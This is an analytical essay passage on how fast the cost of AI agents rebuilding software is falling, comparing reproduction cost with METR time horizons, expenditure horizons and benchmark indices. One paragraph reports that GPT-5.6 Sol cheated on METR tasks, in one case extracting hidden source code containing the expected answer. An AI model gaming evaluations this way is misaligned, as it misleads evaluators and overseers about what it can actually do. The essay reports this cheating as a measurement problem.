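The $20,000 can still be the first point in a series if someone gives a later model the same instructions, tests and access to GCC. The tester would have to stop counting the cost once the new compiler builds the same version of Linux. A stronger model might go on to write the 16-bit code that Opus 4.6 couldn't, and including that work would overstate the cost of matching the original result.

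### Newer models on the same programs

On ProgramBench's 200 programs, the cost per attempt fell from $11.38 with Opus 4.6 to $3.81 with Opus 4.7, which also scored slightly higher. Nearly all of the saving came from making fewer calls to the model. Yang and colleagues report an average of 260 calls per program for Opus 4.6 and 93 for Opus 4.7. The cost per call fell only from 4.4 cents to 4.1 cents.

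An agent may make fewer calls because it works more efficiently or because it gives up sooner, and the cost per attempt doesn't show which. GPT 5.4 cost 33 cents per attempt but never got a program to 95%. Spending per near-copy, meaning a program that reached 95%, fell from $455 to $127, or by a factor of 3.6. These figures are based on only five and six near-copies, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

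According to The Decoder, the cost of the same MirrorCode tasks fell by two-thirds from Anthropic's Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 but tripled from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

List prices seem to explain most of this. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* lists Opus 4.7 at $5 and $25, a third as much. OpenAI raised its prices from $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 to $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Since the costs changed roughly in proportion to the prices, the newer models probably used about as many tokens per task as the older ones.

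Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, while Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. If Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 would each have solved 30%, the cost per solved task fell by a factor of 5.6 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 and doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The doubling doesn't mean that reproducing a given program became more expensive. If a program is simple enough for GPT-5 to reproduce, people could keep using GPT-5 for it, so a new, more expensive model can't raise the cost of the cheapest method. That cost rises only if a company raises the price of an old model or stops selling it.

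The cleanest recent series comes from much smaller jobs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave successive models the same 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5 passed 57 of the 63 runs for $146, and Fable 5.1 passed 58 for $75. The cost per passed run fell by about half, from $2.56 to $1.29.

Other pairs of models show much less progress. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, where agents repeatedly extend their own code, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3.84 per checkpoint and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87 at the same effort setting. Sol solved 14.3% of the checkpoints and Astra 16.3%, so the cost per solved checkpoint fell by 12%, from about $27 to $24. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 14.3%, but at $0.99 per checkpoint, or about $7 per solved one, which is just over a quarter of Sol's cost. The estimated fall therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.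 Opus 5.5 also ran at a lower effort setting and in a different harness, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the model.

### Splitting a fall in cost into its parts

Leaving out the cost of checking, the expected cost of a success is

price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

so a fall in cost is the product of the changes in these three quantities. On ProgramBench, for example, the factor of 3.6 at the 95% bar consists of 2.8 from fewer calls, 1.07 from cheaper calls and 1.2 from a higher success rate.

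The harness affects the cost through the number of tokens and the success rate, so it has no term of its own in the formula. To isolate its effect, testers have to keep the model fixed. Augment's *Same Opus 4.7, 33% fewer tokens* compares two harnesses running Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Augment's harness used 32% fewer tokens than Claude Code and cost 33% less, at nearly the same pass rate. Augment sells that harness, so an independent test would be more convincing. If the result holds, changing the harness alone can cut the cost by a factor of 1.5.

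Suppose that a year of progress brings the following changes for one program:

| What changes | Before | After | Cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.80 | 1.25 |
| Tokens per attempt, from a better model | 300 million | 210 million | 1.43 |
| Tokens per attempt, from a better harness | 210 million | 140 million | 1.5 |
| Success rate | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |

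Together, the changes cut the cost of an attempt from $300 to $112 and the cost per success from $600 to $149. The cost per success falls by a factor of 1.25 × 1.43 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 4, although no single change halves it.

Unlike the other improvements, raising the success rate can only reduce the cost so far, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Going from 2% to 100% would cut the cost fiftyfold, but going from 75% to 100% would cut it by only a quarter. The cost of reproducing a program therefore probably falls fastest soon after agents first manage it, and more slowly once they usually succeed. A forecast based on the first year of successes would be too optimistic.

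The price per token is hard to track because the prices of different kinds of tokens can fall at different rates. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut the price of ordinary input and output by 20% and of cached input by 80%. The tokens used in the Bun port would cost 46% less at the new prices, with three-quarters of the saving coming from cached input, so an index based only on ordinary input and output prices would understate the fall by more than half.

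A model with a higher price per token can also use fewer tokens per task. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes that OpenAI advertises GPT-5.5 as scoring higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens.

### The annual rate on shorter tests

Whole-program reproduction has too short a record to give a reliable annual rate. Shorter benchmarks have a longer one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the regression

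log(cost) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The value of *c* gives the rate at which the cost changes for a fixed score. For models that offered a better score or a lower cost than any earlier one, the results were:

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
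| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

SWE-bench is the closest of the three to software reproduction but has the weakest data. Its estimate comes from 13 data points, and the interval extends below 1, so the data are consistent with a rising cost.

Gundlach and colleagues also separate the causes of the decline. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies can host it, and its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models, which leaves a factor of about 1.15 for shrinking profit margins. Within the open-weight decline, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43, and the remaining factor of 3.2 is algorithmic progress, meaning every technical improvement other than hardware.

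The same calculation for AIME gives almost the same algorithmic factor, 3.3, but a different margin factor, 2.5. The algorithmic factor therefore looks steadier than the margin factor. This is useful for forecasting, because competition can't keep shrinking margins forever.

In an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell much faster, by 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. They tracked the price per token for a given level of performance, and Gundlach and colleagues think this misses the extra tokens that newer reasoning models use. The analysis also covers an earlier period, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Rebuilding a program takes many tokens, so estimates that account for the number of tokens used are the safer guide.

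Both groups found that the cost falls faster at higher levels of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. So the cost of reproducing a program may fall much faster when agents have only just become able to do it than when they have been able to for years.

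Other researchers measure how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the most compute-efficient models to reach each level. A commenter on the post objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could easily be more efficient. The objection is a good one if the aim is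 to measure how fast the best methods improve, and the sixfold figure seems a better guide for that purpose.

These training savings don't translate directly into cheaper reproductions, because users pay to run a model, not to train it. Gundlach and colleagues use the approximation that a model's running cost per token grows with the square root of its training compute. On that basis, a sixfold saving in training makes each token about 2.4 times cheaper to produce, and a 60-fold saving makes it only 7.7 times cheaper. The 2.4-fold figure is fairly close to their threefold estimate, which comes from different data.

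Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates have typically been higher. Using those overestimates in a calculation like Ho's will make recent models look less efficient than they are, and the calculated rate of progress will be too low.

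### Why the most ambitious jobs can get dearer

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best agents may be getting more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. He used METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. He calculated an hourly rate by dividing the budget an agent needs to reach its horizon by the length of the horizon. For OpenAI's o3, the rate was about $350, compared with about $120 for a human engineer.

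Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher rates. If that pattern continues, agents will be able to do month-long jobs some time before anyone would want to pay for them to do so. Ord compared the record-setting models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

He acknowledged that his evidence was limited. He read the costs from a chart of a few models, and the chart's prices for o3 and GPT-5 were estimates based on o1, an older and particularly expensive model.

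Dividing the budget by the horizon also tends to overstate the hourly rate. An agent's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and the budget has to be large enough for those tasks too. Suppose an agent with a horizon of 1.6 hours needs a budget of $10 because some four-hour tasks cost that much. Ord's method gives $6.25 an hour, but even the four-hour tasks cost only $2.50 an hour.

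A later reanalysis of METR's data used the tokens from individual runs instead. Successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost a few percent of human wages, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Counting only successes understates the cost of using agents, but including failed runs raised the cost for some models and still showed no clear trend. This is stronger evidence than Ord's chart, but it comes from tasks that take people hours, and rebuilding a large program takes them weeks or months.

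Ord's worry can be right even while prices fall, because the two concern different jobs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the best available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of any fixed score fell. If the price of running a model falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, getting the best score costs ten times as much as before. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a case of this in software, in which Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about four percentage points but used many more tokens and cost much more.

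Suppose agents learn to reproduce a larger program each year, and the cost of each one then falls fivefold a year:

| Year | Small program | Medium program | Large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |
| 1 | $200 | $3,000 | Not yet possible |
| 2 | $40 | $600 | $9,000 |

The cost of the most expensive successful reproduction can triple every year even if no program becomes more expensive to reproduce. If those costs were $1,000, $3,000 and $9,000, news reports would mostly feature those projects, and a reader could easily conclude that AI programming was becoming unaffordable.

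Ord's hourly rate at the frontier rises if the cost of reproducing a program grows faster than the time a human team would need. With the cost tripling each year, the rate falls by 40% a year if each program takes a human team five times as long as the last, and rises by 50% a year if each takes twice as long. The figures for whole programs are too sparse to tell which case is closer to the truth.

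### Time

The reported times are 14 hours for gotree, 11 days for Bun, two weeks for the compiler, 19 days for a MirrorCode run, and three and a half months for the Copilot runtime. These times are a poor measure of how fast agents work, because the projects used such different numbers of them. Bun had up to 64 agents at once, so it took at most 704 agent-days. The compiler had 16, so it took at most 224. The MirrorCode run used a simple harness with a single agent, so it took at most 19 agent-days, far fewer than the other two, even though it lasted longer.

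Waiting for tests can take up much of a run. To prevent this, Carlini gave his agents a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample throughout, so it could tell when a change broke something, and the samples differed across agents so that together they covered all the tests. An option like this can shorten a project considerably even if the model stays the same.

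A longer run can be a sign that agents have improved, since ProgramBench agents often stopped too early. An agent that can keep making progress for 19 days is more capable than one that gets stuck after an hour. The longest run time will also fall because Epoch AI limits new MirrorCode runs to seven days, even if agents have not become faster.

Kryukov and Petrov's Rails test is the best evidence on speed, since it has times for successive models on the same tasks. The median run took 6.8 minutes with Fable 5 and 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1, a fall of about a fifth, while the total cost fell by about half. Claude Opus 5 was cheaper than Fable 5 but slower, at 9.7 minutes. A forecaster can't assume that time will fall as fast as cost, or that it will fall at all when cost does.

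For software with customers, agents that write code faster may hardly change the completion date. The first Rust version of Anthropic's Messages API took about a week to write but months to check. If the checking took 12 weeks, an agent that wrote the code in one day instead of seven would shorten the project by less than 7%. Any larger reduction would have to come from faster checking, which depends partly on how much code the company is willing to release without anyone reading it.

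## How does reproduction cost compare with task horizons and benchmark scores?

Forecasters have only a short and patchy record of reproduction costs. METR's time horizon has a longer record, with estimates for models going back to 2019. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

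### From timed experts to a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR has over a hundred software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or the time someone took while checking the task. Each agent attempts every task six times.

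Long tasks are usually harder for agents, so METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

METR estimates *h* and β separately for each agent. The 50% horizon is *h*, because the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β is how steeply success falls around that point. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

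horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but β is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first agent's 80% horizon is then 4 hours, and the second's is 1 hour. The second agent completes more of the very long tasks but fails more of the short ones, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the task horizon measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

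### Horizons of the 2026 models

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives task horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess the human time for many of them. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, many different horizons are consistent with its results.

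In May 2026, METR added a notice to its task-horizon chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, so Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating can distort reproduction costs in the same way.

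METR has since added longer tasks and published new results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time. But most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the newest horizons depend on people's guesses, much as the claimed savings on gotree and Bun do.

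Errors in the human times seem to affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people. With a 3.6-month doubling time, an error that size would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months. Including the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

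A subtler problem with the growth rate is that doubling the human time doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. An AI therefore has to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may have come from the particular tasks METR used.

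### One program under both measures

METR fixes a success rate and finds the task length that goes with it. To measure reproduction cost, researchers fix the task and find what a success costs. Suppose a program takes a skilled engineer 100 hours to rebuild, and that β is 1 for every agent:

| Agent | 50% horizon | Success rate on this program | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
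| A | 25 hours | 20% | $200 | $1,000 |
| B | 100 hours | 50% | $200 | $400 |
| B at half the price | 100 hours | 50% | $100 | $200 |
| C | 400 hours | 80% | $160 | $200 |

If B's price halves, the reproduction cost also halves, but the horizon doesn't change. Replacing the cheaper B with C then quadruples the horizon at the same reproduction cost. Forecasters need the horizon to predict which jobs agents will be able to do next year, and the reproduction cost to predict what a known job will cost.

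The success rates in the table come from the fitted curve, and the actual rate for a particular program can be far from it. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The retry formula needs the success rate for the particular program, so a horizon and a price list are not enough to work out the cost of reproducing it.

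The curve can greatly underestimate an agent's chance of success, as gotree shows. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need two to 17 weeks to reproduce it. With β at 1, an agent with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have a 13% chance of completing a two-week (80-hour) task and a 2% chance of completing a 17-week one. Opus 4.7, the next model in the series, produced a nearly perfect copy. METR's page has no horizon for Opus 4.7, and one program is weak evidence, but the result would be surprising if reimplementation were a typical long task.

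A horizon also depends on how much the agent may spend, and METR acknowledges that its method doesn't fully specify a budget. This matters little if agents get stuck long before they cost as much as a person would. But if agents keep improving as they spend more, testers can lengthen their horizons by giving them more tokens. Toby Ord's worry that hourly costs are rising came from comparing horizons with their budgets.

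### Are reproductions really long tasks?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2026 that agents can handle far longer tasks when the result is easy and cheap to check and the work doesn't need many new ideas. He estimated that the 50% horizon on such software tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

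Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks. That is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range for March 2026, which went from a month to several years. He expected a much shorter horizon, closer to hours or days, at a higher success rate of 90%.

His explanation is that an agent can write a test suite and then keep improving its work until the tests pass. If it makes a bad decision in the first hour, it can still discover the mistake in the tenth. On a task without a good check, the same mistake may stay in the work to the end. Easy checking also helps AI companies, which can train models on tasks that a program can score.

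Greenblatt based this partly on his own experiments. He gave agents large software projects and one or two hours' worth of written guidance, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. In one project, they matched or beat a fairly complex commercial program in some respects and fell short in others. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop too early, so he had to nudge them to continue. He didn't name the programs, so nobody can repeat the tests, and he estimated the equivalent human time himself. He thought agents were especially good at reproducing software, among other things.

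A commenter replied that a task may take one person months without requiring anyone to work on it for months. Suppose a company could hire any number of people, but each could spend only a few days on the project. The commenter thought they could probably finish a reimplementation if they had a reference program and ready-made tests. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code and check that everything else still worked. On this view, such a task should count as a few days or a week long, because that is how long any one worker needs to stay on it.

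The commenter also expected a large team of such workers, like AI agents, to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to write code that was hard to maintain. Agents would then look less impressive on work that is harder to split up.

METR applies a rule like this to its own tasks. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Many reproductions fall between these two cases. Gotree's 40 or so commands are largely separate jobs, but they share code for reading and storing data, so a poor early choice in that code would affect them all.

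How well a relay of short-term workers does depends on how long each needs to get up to speed. If one person could do the job in *H* hours, each worker stays for *T* hours, and the first *r* of those go on reading the code and notes, then

total hours = *H* × *T* / (*T* − *r*)

For a 1,000-hour job with 40-hour stints, the relay takes 1,250 hours if reading in takes 8 hours per stint, and 5,000 hours if it takes 32. If reading in takes all 40 hours, the relay never finishes. A reference program and a good test suite keep the reading-in time *r* short, because the newcomer can find out what the code should do without understanding all of it.

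Greenblatt accepted much of the reply. He thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days if the comparison were with a relay. But he wanted to cap the relay's total labour at perhaps 100 times what the job normally takes, since agents succeed on these tasks while costing between 1% and 100% as much as people. He also argued that a one-week relay horizon would be a much bigger achievement than an ordinary one-week horizon, because an agent with it could complete very large projects in pieces. Agents may also be better than people at working this way, because they can read long notes in seconds and so may have a very small *r*.

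The two agree about more than the factor of 20 suggests. They still disagree about how much of agents' success comes from tasks being easy to check and how much from tasks being easy to split up. Carlini's C compiler fits the relay description closely, because each session started with no memory of the one before. Progress slowed near the end, when fixes kept breaking working features. The commenter would expect this once the remaining problems were connected, but Opus 4.6 might have got stuck for other reasons.

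An experiment could vary one property at a time. Testers could choose pairs of programs that take people equally long and have equally good visible tests. One program in each pair would be a collection of separate commands, and the other would be tightly connected, such as a database that handles many users at once. If agents do much worse on the connected programs, being able to split up the work explains a large part of their success. The size of the gap matters because Greenblatt would expect some difference too, since he regards connected systems as harder to build step by step. Removing the visible tests from both programs would make checking harder without changing the structure of the work.

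Researchers could also run the relay with people. At Epoch AI's low estimate for gotree, a relay of two-day stints, each starting with four hours of getting up to speed, would take about 107 hours. At $150 an hour, it would cost $16,000, about as much as six of MirrorCode's most expensive runs, or $136,000 at the high estimate. If the relay finished in roughly the estimated time, gotree would be a poor example of a weeks-long task, however long one engineer might take.

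An advantage of measuring cost is that a forecaster can see whether reproducing a program such as gotree is getting cheaper without deciding how "long" the task is. The dispute over length matters when the forecaster wants to apply the trend to a different kind of work.

Horizons can also be much shorter than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam used general capability scores to estimate horizons that METR hadn't measured. Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and internal company tasks was only two or three times. Even so, no single horizon seems to describe both a MirrorCode task and an ordinary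 day's work at an AI company.

### The expenditure horizon

Some software work, such as making a program faster, has no fixed end point, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents on such work by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

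METR estimated the labor cost of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR asked two of the most prolific contestants how long they had spent on six of their improvements, and got about 14 hours for each 1% gain in speed. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind each contribution. After METR corrected these estimates upward to match the interviews, they came to around 16 hours per 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

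METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each for tokens and for renting chips to run their experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR remeasured their final versions, so their expenditure horizons were $0. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. At $2,500 of human work for each 1% gain in speed, $3,300 would bring a gain of about 1.3%, and the full $10,000 about 4%. Opus 4.8's final version was only about 1.5% faster.

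A buyer should usually stop using the agent well before its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1% gain for its first $500 and then only 0.1% for each further $500, while people achieve a steady 0.2% for every $500, the same rate as in METR's estimate. The agent and the people would each reach a total gain of 1.8% at $4,500. But after the first $500, people provide a larger gain per dollar, so a sensible buyer would switch to them then, having spent $500 on a gain that would have cost $2,500 with people alone. METR calls this $2,000 difference the cost saving, and considers it a better guide to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but harder to estimate and explain.

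Unlike the trend in reproduction cost, the expenditure horizon depends heavily on the human baseline. Raising the assumed human cost of a 1% gain from $1,000 to $10,000 raises Opus 4.8's horizon from $120 to $14,400, a factor of 120. At $1,000, GPT-5.5's horizon is slightly higher than Opus 4.8's.

Contamination was also a problem here. METR first started agents from an old record of about five minutes, but they already knew some of the later improvements. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would apply known speedups. METR discarded those runs and started from a March 2026 record, after checking that the models couldn't name any later improvements. Most reproductions can't avoid contamination this way, because the finished program has usually been public for years.

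An expenditure horizon suits speedruns because any extra speed has some value and people's returns on spending are fairly steady. A reproduction has neither property, since a buyer may have no use for a copy that fails the last few tests, and those tests may be impossible to pass. The cost curves for agents and people may also never cross. Opus 4.7's copy of gotree cost $251, and an engineer would have cost at least $12,000, so there was no budget at which people would have done better before the work was nearly finished. METR expects the same to happen eventually on optimisation problems, where the expenditure horizon will be undefined once agents' returns stop shrinking faster than people's.

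A speedrun can still have a fixed target if someone chooses one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that did something similar with people and AI working together. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a language model. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because the older model's users set the target, the researchers didn't have to choose an arbitrary one. A similar study of reproduction would measure how much supervision a newer model saves, which token costs don't include.

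### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An ordinary benchmark score, the share of tasks a model solves, is much easier to produce than any of these measures. Testers don't need to know how long the tasks take humans, and they can compare dozens of models in a few days. They usually limit costs by capping what an agent may spend, often at about $1 to $10 per task.

When a benchmark caps spending per task, its score rises only when the cost of a task falls below the cap. Suppose the cost of reproducing a program falls from $1,000 to $100, then to $20, and then to $5, and that the agent needs only one attempt. A benchmark with a $10 cap counts the program as a failure until the cost reaches $5. The fiftyfold fall from $1,000 to $20 doesn't change the score, so the fourfold fall to $5 looks like a sudden breakthrough. A further fall to 50 cents wouldn't change the score either.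 With many tasks of different costs, some are always crossing the cap, and the score rises more smoothly until the model solves nearly all of them.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best explain the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. New, harder benchmarks can extend the scale when models reach 100% on old ones.

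An overall score can hide which skills improved. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The software figure is more useful for forecasting the cost of ports, though it still combines several kinds of programming.

The index's scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI could add ten to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty, or double the spacing between them and adjust the curves to match, and the index would fit the scores just as well. A company therefore can't tell from a three-point gain whether a port will cost 10% less or 90% less. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the index, but that neither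 met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has a good scale. To compare the size of two advances, forecasters need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis says that every available measure tracks something related to capability and can distort it. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a clear example of this distortion in time horizons.

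Reproduction cost is measured in dollars, so a fall from $1,000 to $500 has a definite meaning for whoever is paying. But the agents may not have improved as much as they did when the cost fell from $2,000 to $1,000. The earlier fall might have come from a new ability to plan large programs, and the later one from a price cut. Dollars work well for forecasting what reproductions will cost, but they have the same problem as any other scale when people use them to forecast capability in general.

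The measures also rely on automatic scoring. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that their code often worked but wasn't usable as is, because of problems with tests, formatting or quality. METR (2026) later had open-source maintainers review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that taking the scores at face value can overstate how useful agents are. In the NanoGPT test, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only 50–60% of the two best agents' speed gains. This problem is easier to correct when measuring reproduction cost, because a tester can require the software to pass human review and include the price of that review in the total.

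Epoch AI finds that recent progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Reproducing software is an extreme case of such work, because the result can be checked against the original program. If the cost of reproduction fell at an accelerating rate, that would be consistent with the trend in the other measures, but forecasters would learn little from it about work that is hard to check.

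The four approaches differ most in what they hold fixed and in where they stop being useful:

| | Reproduction cost | Time horizon | Expenditure horizon | Benchmark score or index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | A program and its acceptance bar | A success rate, usually 50% | An optimisation problem and its starting point | A set of tasks, often with a spending cap |
| Unit | Dollars, or days for wall-clock time | Hours of skilled human work | Dollars | Percent, or points on an index |
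| Human data needed | None for a trend, but a baseline for comparison with people | A time for every task | The cost of human improvements | Usually none |
| Cost to run | From $251 for gotree to $2,600 for a run on one of the largest MirrorCode programs | About 1,000 agent runs, plus pay for the experts | Up to $10,000 per run on NanoGPT | Often $1 to $10 per task |
| Exposure to contamination | High, because most targets are public programs | Lower for METR's private tasks | High if later improvements are public | High for public tasks |
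| Stops being informative | Before the first success, and when the cost nears zero | When agents complete most of the longest tasks | When agents make no real gains, or no longer fall behind people at large budgets | Near 0% and 100% for a score, and when an index runs out of harder benchmarks |

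## Does cheap reproduction mean that other work is getting cheap?

The falling cost of reproducing software is good evidence that other work is getting cheaper if a program can quickly check the results of that work, as with moving software to a new chip. It is weaker evidence about new software, because someone still has to decide what to build, and weaker still about AI research, where testing an idea can cost more than coming up with it. It provides very little evidence about whether companies will spend less on software overall.

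### What the original program supplies

Someone who copies a program gets several things free that the developer of a new one has to pay for.

An agent copying gotree doesn't have to find out which commands biologists need, because the existing program already defines what to build. Developers of new software usually have to build a version, show it to users and change it. Suppose it takes four versions to get a program right, and each costs $12,000 to build by hand (the low estimate for gotree) and $5,000 to try out with users. The total is $68,000. If agents build each version for $251, the total falls to about $21,000. This makes the whole project about three times cheaper, even though building is 48 times cheaper.

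The original also shows that some design works, and agents porting it can read that design. Without an existing design to follow, an agent may choose a structure that can't support later features. This happens often, judging by Snorkel AI's test of repeated extensions, in which even GPT-6 Astra fully solved only about one checkpoint in six. A messy program also costs more to change, since agents have to reread more of it each time.

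A reference program can show what should happen for any input, at almost no cost. Carlini's agents stayed stuck on the Linux kernel until he let them compile part of it with GCC. For new software, a person has to decide what should happen in unusual cases. If a program has 500 such cases and each takes six minutes to decide, that is 50 hours of work, or $7,500 at $150 an hour, which is 30 times the cost of the whole gotree run.

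Tests are also cheap to write when the software already exists. Yang and colleagues spent at most $9 per program on tests, but their agents could run the original program to get the right answers. New software has no original to run, so an agent that misunderstands a requirement can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests, and the tests will still pass.

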